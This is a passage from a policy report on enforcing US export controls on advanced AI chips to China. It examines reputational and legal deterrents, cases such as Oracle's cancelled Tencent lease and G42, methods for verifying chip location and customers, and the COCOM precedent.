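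A court might also object to the timing. In 2012 the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department's new reading of its overtime rules, partly because it would have punished drug companies for a practice the department had tolerated for decades. BIS tolerated large rentals for only about three years, but it had also published advice that seemed to allow them. That history should make it hard to prove a wilful violation, which a criminal case requires. A civil penalty is easier to impose, and a company may settle even if it thinks it was right. Seagate said it had believed its sales to Huawei were lawful when it made them.

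A supplier that sent $500 million of servers to a data centre in 2024, knowing that one Chinese company would use most of them, could in theory owe $1 billion in penalties. According to WilmerHale, BIS says that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Disclosing may reduce the penalty, but the company also concedes much of a legal argument that it might have won.

Operators with large Chinese customers are less able to wait because of the February 2027 licence deadline. An application will presumably have to state how much computing power each customer uses. If one customer has used most of a data centre since 2024, the application could give BIS the evidence for a penalty under the 2023 rule. Some operators may therefore prefer to drop the customer quietly, and others may keep them and not apply.

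## Reputational costs for companies and states

Some companies have turned away Chinese customers they could still lawfully serve. If they did so to protect their reputations, a restriction might deter evasion even where nobody can punish it. But a company may also drop a customer because it expects the business to become illegal, or because a supplier or government might otherwise cut it off. R in the cost model combines lost reputation and lost supply, though only lost supply depends on someone having the power to withhold chips.

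### What a broken promise costs a state

Most of the theory concerns states and treaties. The law professor Andrew Guzman argued in 2002 that a state that breaks a promise makes its later promises less credible, and so gets less in return for them. His *Reputation and International Law* (2006) turns this into a simple model in which other states know roughly how great a burden compliance places on a state. They expect a state with a good reputation to comply if the burden is no greater than X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower level, Y.

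Suppose a host country has promised to stop re-exports of chips to China. A reliable state would keep the promise if doing so cost up to 10 in lost trade, and an unreliable state only if it cost up to 4. If the cost is 3, any state would keep the promise, so the country earns no credit for doing so. (Guzman's example is Iceland, which would gain nothing by promising not to invade Lesotho.) If the cost is 7, whether the country keeps the promise shows whether it is reliable. At 12, where the temptation to break the promise is greatest, everyone expects the country to break it, so the country loses no reputation by doing so.

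Since China never accepted the American rules, the theory of reputational costs fits suppliers and host countries better than it fits China. After the allegations about Megaspeed, Malaysia's trade ministry said that the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Malaysia wants more data centres, which need chips, so it has good reason to want to be believed.

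States can also limit the damage after an accusation. According to Morse and Pratt (2019), who studied torture accusations against Sweden and Israel, an accused state first denies the violation or calls it an accident. It then plays down the violation or recommits to the rules, depending on whether it cares more about audiences at home or abroad. Malaysia's statement is a recommitment aimed largely at Washington.

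### Why the damage may not spread

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that one breach makes a state untrustworthy in everything, because states keep some agreements much better than others and their partners can see it. If one breach did have that effect, even a minor one would do the state great harm.

Their explanation starts with how the burden of complying with an agreement varies over time. Suppose a state has one agreement worth 10 to it and another worth 3, and the burden of complying with each rises to 5. The state drops the second and keeps the first, which gives its partners in the first no new reason to worry. If it had dropped the more valuable agreement, partners in the lesser one would have had good reason to expect the same. A breach therefore damages trust only in agreements that face similar pressures and that the state values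 no more than the one it broke. If the Netherlands let its companies sell restricted chipmaking machines to China, the United States would trust it less on other technology controls but would hardly doubt its commitment to NATO.

Downs and Jones also distinguish lost reputation from what they call a linkage penalty, in which a state punishes a breach in one area by withdrawing cooperation in another. A state that has lost trust in a partner protects itself in the areas where another breach would hurt it most, while a state that wants to coerce the partner withdraws cooperation where the partner will feel it most. For example, the United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry to the World Trade Organization to pressure it over human rights, not because it thought a government that jailed dissidents would cheat on tariffs.

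Guzman replies that a state with separate reputations in different fields still has reputations to protect. A good record in trade gives it a stronger reason to keep its next trade agreement, and reputation can tip a close decision without outweighing everything else. This is a fair answer, but it implies that a state with a poor record in some field has little reputation left to lose there.

Governments make the decisions about compliance, and they don't last as long as states. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, points out that a government with two years left in office may ignore reputational damage that the state will suffer in year three. A new government may also be able to repair the damage easily if other states blame its predecessor. A breach can even make a government look more likely to comply with other agreements. For example, a Green Party government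 that broke a trade agreement in order to protect forests would probably be a good partner in an environmental treaty.

An offender's loss of reputation usually takes the form of exclusion, which may also defeat the purpose of the agreement. Brewster gives the examples of climate change and nuclear weapons, where a treaty needs as many members as possible. Chip controls have the same problem, because if the other suppliers shut out a country that had let chips through, they would lose what influence they had over its exports.

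*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that other states treat a breach of a security commitment as a sign of a dangerous lack of restraint, so the offender loses more than the chance to join future treaties. That might deter a state from breaking a treaty on military AI, if one existed, but it has little bearing on a state whose companies buy goods that a foreign government wants to keep from them.

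Brewster's most damaging criticism is that if nobody can measure the harm from a lost reputation, a theorist can attribute every case of compliance to reputation and explain every violation by saying that other interests outweighed it. The same problem arises with companies, because they seldom say why they dropped a customer.

### The audience in China

A Chinese company that gets around American controls answers mainly to people who reject those controls, so criticism from Washington does it little harm at home. But Chinese officials don't necessarily approve of every way of getting Nvidia chips, since many of them would rather the company bought from Huawei.

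In late 2025, Chinese regulators told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report carried in Al Bayan's *الصين تحظر استخدام الرقائق الأجنبية في مراكز البيانات الحكومية*. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The order covered even Nvidia's H20, which the United States allowed China to buy. Reuters' sources did not know whether the order applied nationwide. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so a company that ignores the state's preference for domestic chips could lose funding as well as its standing with patriotic customers.

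### Oracle and Tencent

The Financial Times reported on 4 November 2026 that the American cloud company Oracle had cancelled a five-year lease of about 100,000 advanced AI chips to Tencent. The newspaper had revealed the deal, worth an estimated $7 billion, that autumn. Oracle was to house the chips in several of its data centres in Southeast Asia, giving Tencent nearly seven times as many as in its contract with Datasection. Reuters could not immediately verify the cancellation, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not answer its questions (*Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026).

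Such leases were allowed at the time, according to 24 Chasa's *Американци отмениха сделка за 7 млрд. долара с китайска фирма*, which recounts a Financial Times story. Two people told the Financial Times that US officials had raised concerns with Oracle. One also said that senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had asked Tencent to support Chinese chipmakers. So Oracle's side may not have been the only one that wanted to end the deal.

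Fear of coming regulation is a good explanation for Oracle's part in it. BIS issued the remote-access rule twelve days after the report. If the chips were B200s, the lease would have been about 300 times the rule's threshold, and Oracle would have needed a licence to provide them. Officials who knew the rule was coming had an obvious reason to tell Oracle about it, though no report establishes that they did.

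Oracle also had other business that depended on the administration's goodwill. It had joined the group that took over TikTok's American operations, and Asianet Newsable's *Why Is ORCL Stock Sliding Overnight?* reports that Oracle was raising $20 billion by selling shares and bonds. A quarrel with the White House could have hurt both the TikTok venture and the fundraising, which would be a linkage penalty in the sense Downs and Jones describe.

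There is little evidence of a wider concern about reputation. Oracle remained a main supplier to ByteDance in the region, which suggests that serving Chinese AI developers had not itself become shameful. Investors did not visibly reward the company either. Its shares fell by more than 2% overnight, although unexpected election results were also weighing on them.

Giving up the lease cost Oracle fairly little. The lease would have brought in about $1.4 billion a year, less than 2% of Oracle's annualised revenue for its latest quarter, and Oracle had a backlog of $664 billion in contracts. A small operator that had built a data centre for Tencent could not have given up the lease as easily. The loss was more serious for Tencent, because strong demand in Southeast Asia had already led to higher prices, longer contracts and larger advance payments.

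### Nvidia's condition for cloud companies

A day before the Oracle story, the Financial Times reported, citing five people, that Nvidia had told its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia's sales staff and regional managers had passed on the condition by word of mouth since the summer. It applied worldwide, but only to new contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* says Nvidia does not appear to have put the condition in any official document.

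Libertad Digital's *Nvidia limita el acceso de China a sus chips* (2026) reports that two of the sources called the condition a precaution against criticism from American lawmakers and others. This is the best direct evidence of a reputational motive in any of the chip cases. But lawmakers can also pass laws, and the House had already passed a bill on remote access, so a company that tries to placate them may be trying to prevent a rule.

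The 51% figure also suggests a legal motive. BIS now says its 2023 rule covered data centres where one Chinese company used more than half the computing power. If at least 51% of an operator's business comes from elsewhere, no Chinese customer can account for half of it. The match isn't exact, because an operator with several sites could still fill one of them with a single Chinese customer. It may also be a coincidence, since 51% is the obvious way to ask for a majority.

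Nvidia reportedly told its partners orally to cut their exposure to China, which suggests it was not seeking public credit. According to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, the company neither confirmed nor denied the report to AFP. Its statement praised a policy of encouraging cloud companies to "win business everywhere they can", nearly the opposite of the reported instruction. Nvidia has to answer to Congress but would also like to sell to China again, and an unwritten instruction lets it tell each audience something different.

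Cloud companies have a simpler reason to obey, which is that they need Nvidia's next chips. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* reports that Nvidia cut the number of Asian companies approved to buy them by more than half in 2026. A Singapore provider complained that it was hard to find enough customers outside China and the United States, and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business". If it complied despite this, it did so to keep its supply of chips.

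Nvidia's condition still lets operators rent many chips to Chinese companies. If revenue is proportional to chips, an operator with 10,000 B200s can rent them 4,900, whereas the November rule requires a licence for more than 333. The condition is stricter than the November rule only for operators with fewer than about 680 B200s. An operator can also meet the condition by adding other customers, without renting fewer chips to Chinese companies.

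Smugglers have much less to lose than cloud companies. TechRadar puts the October 2026 price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at about $600,000 internationally and $2.8 million in China, a difference of $2.2 million. If a reseller kept all of that and had a 15% chance of being punished, only an expected loss of almost $15 million per rack when punished would deter it. The maximum civil fine is twice the Chinese price, or $5.6 million. The remaining $9 million or so would have to come from prison, lost supply or lost reputation, and a front company with no other business doesn't have a reputation worth that much.

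Nvidia came under more scrutiny in November, and the Korea Times reports that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Because the scrutiny wasn't only about export controls, the resignation is poor evidence of how much failing to vet customers would harm an executive. Some of the blame fell on the government. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. A company can hardly be expected to refuse sales to protect its reputation when the responsible department hasn't decided to stop them.

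### G42

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 the company said it had also sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance.

None of those ties was illegal for a company in Abu Dhabi. But G42 needed American chips, and the United States had extended its licence requirements to the Gulf in 2023. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42 over alleged links to the Chinese military, which the company denied. Three months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under security commitments that both governments helped negotiate. In November 2025 the Commerce Department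 authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

Guzman's theory fits this case quite well. G42 wanted American officials to believe that it would not pass technology to China, and giving up profitable Chinese ties made that promise more credible than words alone would have. But the reward was a supply of American chips, which the United States could withhold. If Huawei had been able to offer equally good chips in large numbers, G42 would have had much less reason to give up those ties.

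The sale may also not have fully separated G42 from its Chinese investments. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company with the same chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, reportedly took over the fund that had held them. G42 could then truthfully tell Washington that it no longer owned the investments, while people close to the company kept an interest in how they performed.

### The companies that left Russia

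After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many more companies had to decide whether to keep operating in Russia, because most consumer business there remained legal. The Japanese clothing chain Uniqlo at first kept its Russian stores open, and its founder called clothing a necessity of life. Within days, after an outcry abroad, the company suspended its Russian operations. Japanese law had not required this, and no supplier had threatened to stop selling it cloth. Uniqlo cited operating difficulties and the worsening conflict, but criticism is the most likely reason it reversed its decision so quickly.

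Shell is a less clear example. In early March 2022 it lawfully bought a cargo of Russian crude oil at a large discount, and Ukraine's foreign minister publicly condemned it. Four days after the purchase, Shell apologised and promised to withdraw from Russian oil and gas. The American and British governments announced that day that they would ban or phase out imports of Russian oil.

Researchers disagree about how many companies left Russia. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and colleagues at Yale graded companies on their response in a public list. Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani, two business scholars in Switzerland, instead looked for completed sales of Russian subsidiaries.

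| | Sonnenfeld and colleagues | Evenett and Pisani |
|---|---|---|
| Companies examined | Mainly large multinationals | 1,404 EU and G7 companies with Russian subsidiaries |
| What counted | Leaving, suspending or cutting back beyond what sanctions required | Selling or closing at least one subsidiary |
| Result in 2022 | More than 1,000 companies | About 120 companies, or 8.5% |

Both results can be true. A company that closed its shops but kept its subsidiary and leases would count in the first study but not the second, and an exporter without a subsidiary could appear only in the first. Sonnenfeld objected that the Swiss sample included obscure firms that were Western only on paper. The objection is partly valid, but a list of famous companies is biased in the opposite direction because they have the most to lose from bad publicity.

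The studies also measure different degrees of commitment. An announcement is often enough to satisfy critics, and a company can reverse a suspension once public attention fades. McDonald's sold its Russian restaurants but kept an option to buy them back within 15 years.

Evenett and Pisani found that the companies that left had earned only 6.5% of the whole group's pre-tax profits in Russia but employed 15.3% of its workers there. Less profitable businesses were therefore more likely to leave, much as states more readily accept treaties that require them to change little. This pattern also complicates the finding by Sonnenfeld and colleagues that investors rewarded companies for leaving, because a company with little at stake in Russia could leave easily and its shares might have done better anyway.

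Russia also made it harder for Western companies to leave. By the end of 2022 it required Western owners to get official approval for a sale and to accept at most half the assessed value. In July 2023 it seized control of the Russian businesses of Danone and Carlsberg, which had both been trying to sell them. The low number of completed exits therefore understates how many companies wanted to leave.

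Even this unusually strong test is only a partial guide to chips. Uniqlo's customers knew what it sold and could shop elsewhere, and the war appalled many of them. Few people outside the industry could name the company that runs a data centre in Johor, and its customers have no obvious reason to leave over Alibaba renting the racks next to theirs. The greater risk to the company is that Nvidia will stop selling it chips.

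## Checking where chips are and who uses them

Nvidia can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, and a court can fine it, but only after somebody notices the violation. In the cost model, better checks raise p, the chance of getting caught, which makes every penalty a stronger deterrent. Checking a server's location can show that it was smuggled into the wrong country. If a Chinese company rents chips in Johor, however, the chips are where the seller said they would be, so a check has to identify who is using them.

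Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that they think could be in use within about a year. Six check where chips are, two check who the customer is, and two check what the customer does with the computing power. BIS or private auditors could carry out most of them, though BIS doesn't yet have a system for accrediting auditors. The researchers based their effectiveness ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

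### Inspecting the chips

An exporter's compliance staff, an auditor or BIS can check shipping documents without entering anyone's building, and language models could do much of the reading. Avellar and Grunewald would use these checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers, because shipping documents are unreliable evidence of where smuggled chips end up.

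A site visit provides much stronger evidence. The inspector picks a random sample from a list of the chips that should be there and checks their serial numbers. The sample can be small. If 5% of the listed chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the list has 2,000 chips or 20,000. The inspector needs an accurate list, which BIS often lacks.

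Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective but labour-intensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case show that the effectiveness of a visit depends on how inspectors work. One defendant allegedly also posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Inspectors should therefore check the credentials of the people who meet them, look for tampered labels and make sure the machines run. An advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that it can use to sign a message when switched on. A smuggler can copy a serial-number sticker onto a dummy, but the dummy can't produce this signature.

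Inspectors can check a data centre by video instead of travelling to it. The data centre can install fixed cameras, as UN inspectors did at missile-engine test stands in Iraq, or an employee can carry a camera around while an auditor gives directions. The main danger is faked video, which AI can now generate in real time. To make faking harder, the auditor can make unexpected requests, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Cameras can also sign their footage cryptographically and film each other to reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald rate both forms of video inspection as medium, because a sophisticated smuggler could still get past them.

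BIS could also make random return requests, in which it picks a serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS would need a register of who owns each chip, and secure storage and trained staff at those offices. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

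They expect little disruption, because data centres already replace chips that fail. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, the replacement rate was about 0.45% a year. This supports their expectation if BIS samples the whole market lightly, but less so if it tests one company. To have a 95% chance of catching an operator that has diverted a tenth of its chips, BIS would have to request about 29 of the operator's chips, while an operator with 1,000 chips normally replaces only four or five a year.

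Return requests work best against a front company that has sent on everything it bought, because a single request would expose it. The smuggler could try to fly the chip back from Shenzhen in time, but would have to find it, remove it from a working server and get it through customs. A bigger problem is that the front company may no longer exist. Grunewald told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) that chips are typically relabelled and shipped to China while the shell companies disappear.

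### Timing a signal

Computers can check a chip's location more often than inspectors can. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key so that no other chip can answer for it. The server measures how long the exchange takes. Since the signal has to travel both ways,

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables bend and equipment takes time to process the message.

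A quick reply therefore proves that a chip is near, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly. Hong Kong is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and any faster reply rules out Hong Kong. The test is harder to pass near China's border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the border, so a server there would need replies in well under two milliseconds to rule out China.

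Some replies from honest owners' chips take much longer than others because they pass through the data centre's software, network cards and routers. If the server rejects every slow reply, it will wrongly flag honest owners, but each extra millisecond it allows lets a smuggled chip be about 100 km farther away by fibre. The smuggler can put a relay in Malaysia that passes the message to a chip in China and sends back the chip's genuine signature. Avellar and Grunewald add that a smuggler with a fast private fibre link could make a chip seem closer than it is, and that anyone who takes over a landmark server can falsify the measurements.

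Rajaraman and colleagues propose reducing the variation in reply times by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip, so that the message doesn't pass through the owner's computers. In their simulations, ordinary 5G replies took from 27 to 57 milliseconds. A faster 5G service cut the spread to 2.6 milliseconds, which by their formula would hide a relay of at most 260 km. But the simulated network had only one device and no other traffic, and the design can't help with chips already sold.

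Signal timing over ordinary networks is much closer to deployment, and engineers have built a basic version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is only the price of about 44 servers in the Earthmade order. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, but it works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it can't track chips in transit, such as a shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur.

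Instead of faking a smuggled chip's location, its new owner can stop it from responding to location checks. BIS would then know that the chip was missing, which could be enough to stop further supplies to the original buyer, but the chip would still work. Rajaraman and colleagues propose preventing this by letting the chip run only while it holds a short-lived permission, which is renewed each time it passes the location check. Controls of this kind are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that building controls into chips would take 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

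### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool that can help locate its chips. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described an early version as an optional software update that would use communication delays to indicate which country a chip was in. The product, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026. Nvidia presents it mainly as a way to monitor the condition and efficiency of large numbers of chips.

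Nvidia has since begun to require it of some customers. In early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a wider requirement that newer cloud companies outside the United States provide location information for US government audits, as The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips in person after delivery.

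Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It also has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will check locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. But Epoch's total includes other companies' chips and chips in the United States.

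The software also runs on the customer's own servers, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator can disable or remove it. Cryptographic proof of a chip's identity makes false reports harder, but TecnoAndroid says the tool offers this only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H100, a chip from the older Hopper generation. Fleet Intelligence is therefore most useful with companies that need more chips from Nvidia and have a reason to keep the software running.

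Another weakness of Nvidia's own checks is that the company profits from the sales it is checking. In the autumn, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The listing doesn't show that Nvidia miscounted, but even a perfect count would show only that the chips were in the right building, not which Chinese companies were renting them.

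The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved its version in March 2026. The committee's version would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible, but that objection is harder to make now that Nvidia requires it of its own customers.

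On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the bill to the same defence package as the AI Overwatch Act, so it too still needed a final vote. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the bill as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. If the Commerce Department interprets this as allowing inventories that data centres compile themselves, the law could add little to the documents that smugglers already falsify.

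### Identifying the customer and its work

None of the location checks would have found anything wrong with Tencent's use of Datasection's chips. To find out who is behind a purchase or rental, a seller has to trace the customer's owners. Exporters usually collect a company's name, address, incorporation date and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose adding the names and shareholdings of the ultimate owners, the senior executives, the intended use and the chips' destination. The seller or an auditor would then run these details through a commercial screening service, which searches corporate filings for links to companies on American restriction lists.

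The service can find only what is in its records. It could easily miss a connection like Alibaba's with Megaspeed, since part of the ownership chain was in the Cayman Islands, which don't publish who ultimately owns a company. A check before the sale also can't reveal what the customer does afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as medium.

An accredited auditor could review whether sellers had made the checks properly. BIS might require an audit whenever a customer bought more than a set number of chips in a year. A seller could avoid the audit by not reporting such a customer, so BIS would have to compare the reports with its shipping records. An auditor that the seller chooses and pays also has a reason to be less thorough.

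When chips are rented, the data centre has to identify the customer, and the November 2026 rule requires chip suppliers to find out how it does so. Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one provider can go to another, or split its work among several. Providers would have to share information to notice this, as banks do to detect fraud.

Finding out what a customer does with the computing power is harder still. A seller can compare the declared use with the customer's line of business. A small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips ought to raise questions, but a front company can call itself an AI developer. Avellar and Grunewald give this check a low rating.

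They have more confidence in audits of how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer, which they rate as medium. The company would go through its allocation logs and billing records and calculate:

operations = peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

A B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations per second. If Tencent's 15,000 chips ran at 40% of that rate for 30 days, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, seven times the training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If the operator reported 20% instead of 40%, the calculated total would halve, and an auditor might need the data centre's electricity readings to detect the error.

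The November rule avoids this problem because it limits the capacity that Chinese customers can use, not the operations they perform, so an auditor mainly has to count the chips available to them. When Avellar and Grunewald proposed such audits, there was no limit on ordinary commercial rentals to enforce, but the audits now look like one of the more useful methods. They are fairly intrusive, since usage records can reveal a customer's plans, and they can't identify a Chinese customer that has hidden its owners.

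Software can also recognise some kinds of work from a data centre's use of power, memory and network connections. Ansari cites tests in which it identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. It would also be of limited help with the November rule's exemption for recommender systems, because companies train those too and the software would have to tell one kind of AI training from another.

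### What BIS can do itself

BIS is too small to do most of this work. In the mid-2020s it had fewer than 600 employees to control exports of everything from machine tools to dangerous viruses. It carried out about 1,500 checks abroad on all these goods in fiscal year 2023. It generally needed the host government's consent to visit a site. At the time, one export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia.

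Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. If BIS spent all 1,500 of its yearly checks on them, it would need seven to 20 years to visit each one once. Most of them contain no restricted chips, so BIS has to choose which ones to visit. The best argument for signal timing is that inspectors could use it to decide where to look.

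BIS's budget was $191 million in both 2024 and 2025. For 2026 the administration requested $303 million, and Congress provided about $235 million. The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027. How much BIS will receive is uncertain, but Avellar and Grunewald think even the full amount would leave it short of resources, so they prefer methods that private companies can carry out.

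Tips from people inside a smuggling operation could also save BIS a lot of searching. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act and sent it to the House. The bill would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that BIS collects because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. An employee who exposed a case like that of Applied Materials could receive $25 million to $76 million. The incentive is much weaker at a front company that has no money to pay a fine.

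### Finding undeclared data centres

These methods start with a chip, a building or a customer that somebody already knows about. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting known nuclear sites, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. An international agreement to limit AI development would face the same risk if a state could declare some of its data centres and hide others.

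*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests six largely independent sources of evidence about compliance with agreements covering thousands of advanced chips. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States could probably evade the technical methods until engineers develop them much further. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people a secret project needs and how loyal those people are.

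Large data centres can be identified from physical signs more reliably than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the most distinctive sign, the cooling equipment, disappears as sites get smaller.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
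| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One estimate is that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody tries to hide them. The evidence for this limit is thin, because it comes from a single computer program that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Electricity records could also help if the utility cooperates, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

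INF Tech's rented chips in Indonesia, equivalent to about 5,200 H100s, would fall below this limit. The limit is 13 times the November rule's rental threshold of 758 H100s. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to train the same model in a smaller data centre, which is much harder to tell from a supermarket.

A state determined to hide a data centre could probably conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents can't be ruled out, though the upper end would be difficult. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips, of which 4.5 million have not been traced to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these but still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000.

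An agreement would therefore need states to declare their existing chips when they join, and inspectors to follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to follow new chips because so few companies make advanced chips, memory and lithography machines. But they set aside questions of sovereignty, and the plan works only if China opens its factories to inspectors too.

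### Which routes the checks cover

Under the American restrictions, the most effective location checks address diversion but do almost nothing about purchases through affiliates or rentals. Customer checks cover more routes but are easier to deceive. No method covers China's domestic chips or better algorithms. A satellite may show a huge data centre in Guizhou, but BIS has no way to inspect the Ascend chips inside it, and inspections cannot stop developers from using a more efficient training method.

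In the table, "partly" means that a method can expose careless or moderately skilled evasion. The ratings are those of Avellar and Grunewald.

| Method | Rating | Purchase through an affiliate | Diversion | Rental abroad | Domestic chips or better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Low | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Site visits | High | No | Yes | No | No |
| Video inspections | Medium | No | Partly | No | No |
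| Random return requests | High | No | Yes | No | No |
| Signal timing | High | No | Yes, once installed | No | No |
| Know-your-customer checks and their audit | Medium | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Comparison with line of business | Low | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Audits of computing power supplied | Medium | No | No | Yes, if the customer's owners are known | No |

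## Collective regimes and countries outside them

BIS generally needs a host government's consent to inspect a data centre, and an American export ban does little if a company elsewhere makes the same product. A norm that many governments share could help with both problems, because each member would withhold its own products and enforce the rules with its own police and customs officers. But the members first have to agree on what to withhold, and a country that stays outside can keep selling.

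### How COCOM worked

The nearest precedent for the chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic technology to communist countries. It began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 and had 16 members by 1987, according to a presidential statement in the Reagan Library (1987). *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes COCOM as a "gentlemen's agreement". It had no treaty, its lists were secret, and it could not punish a member that ignored them.

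COCOM kept separate lists for nuclear items, munitions and industrial goods with military uses. Member governments could approve sales of about half the items on the industrial list themselves. To sell the Soviet Union anything more sensitive, a member had to ask the others for an exception. The others had 18 days to decide, with a possible two-week extension, and any one of them could block the sale.

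Because COCOM required unanimity, both exceptions and new restrictions were hard to get approved. In the 1980s the American control list had 214 categories, 124 of which matched COCOM's. The United States controlled the other 90 without its allies. The allies had more to lose from controls, since trade with the Soviet bloc made up 2 to 6% of the larger European countries' trade, compared with 1.7% of American exports.

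Members left enforcement to their own customs officers and police. An importing government could certify that goods had arrived and would not leave again without its permission, but goods were still diverted through three non-members, Sweden, Austria and Switzerland. Companies in these countries also sold some of the listed products themselves.

Members sometimes broke the rules too. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then agreed because similar presses were available from France. COCOM still rejected the sale, because the French had never admitted to supplying such machines. Investigators found that France had exported them without asking COCOM. The Soviet Union got its presses, while Cyril Bath, which had asked for permission, lost the business. Wrubel writes that the US government overlooked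 such evasions by allies because it feared that pressuring them would break up the committee.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

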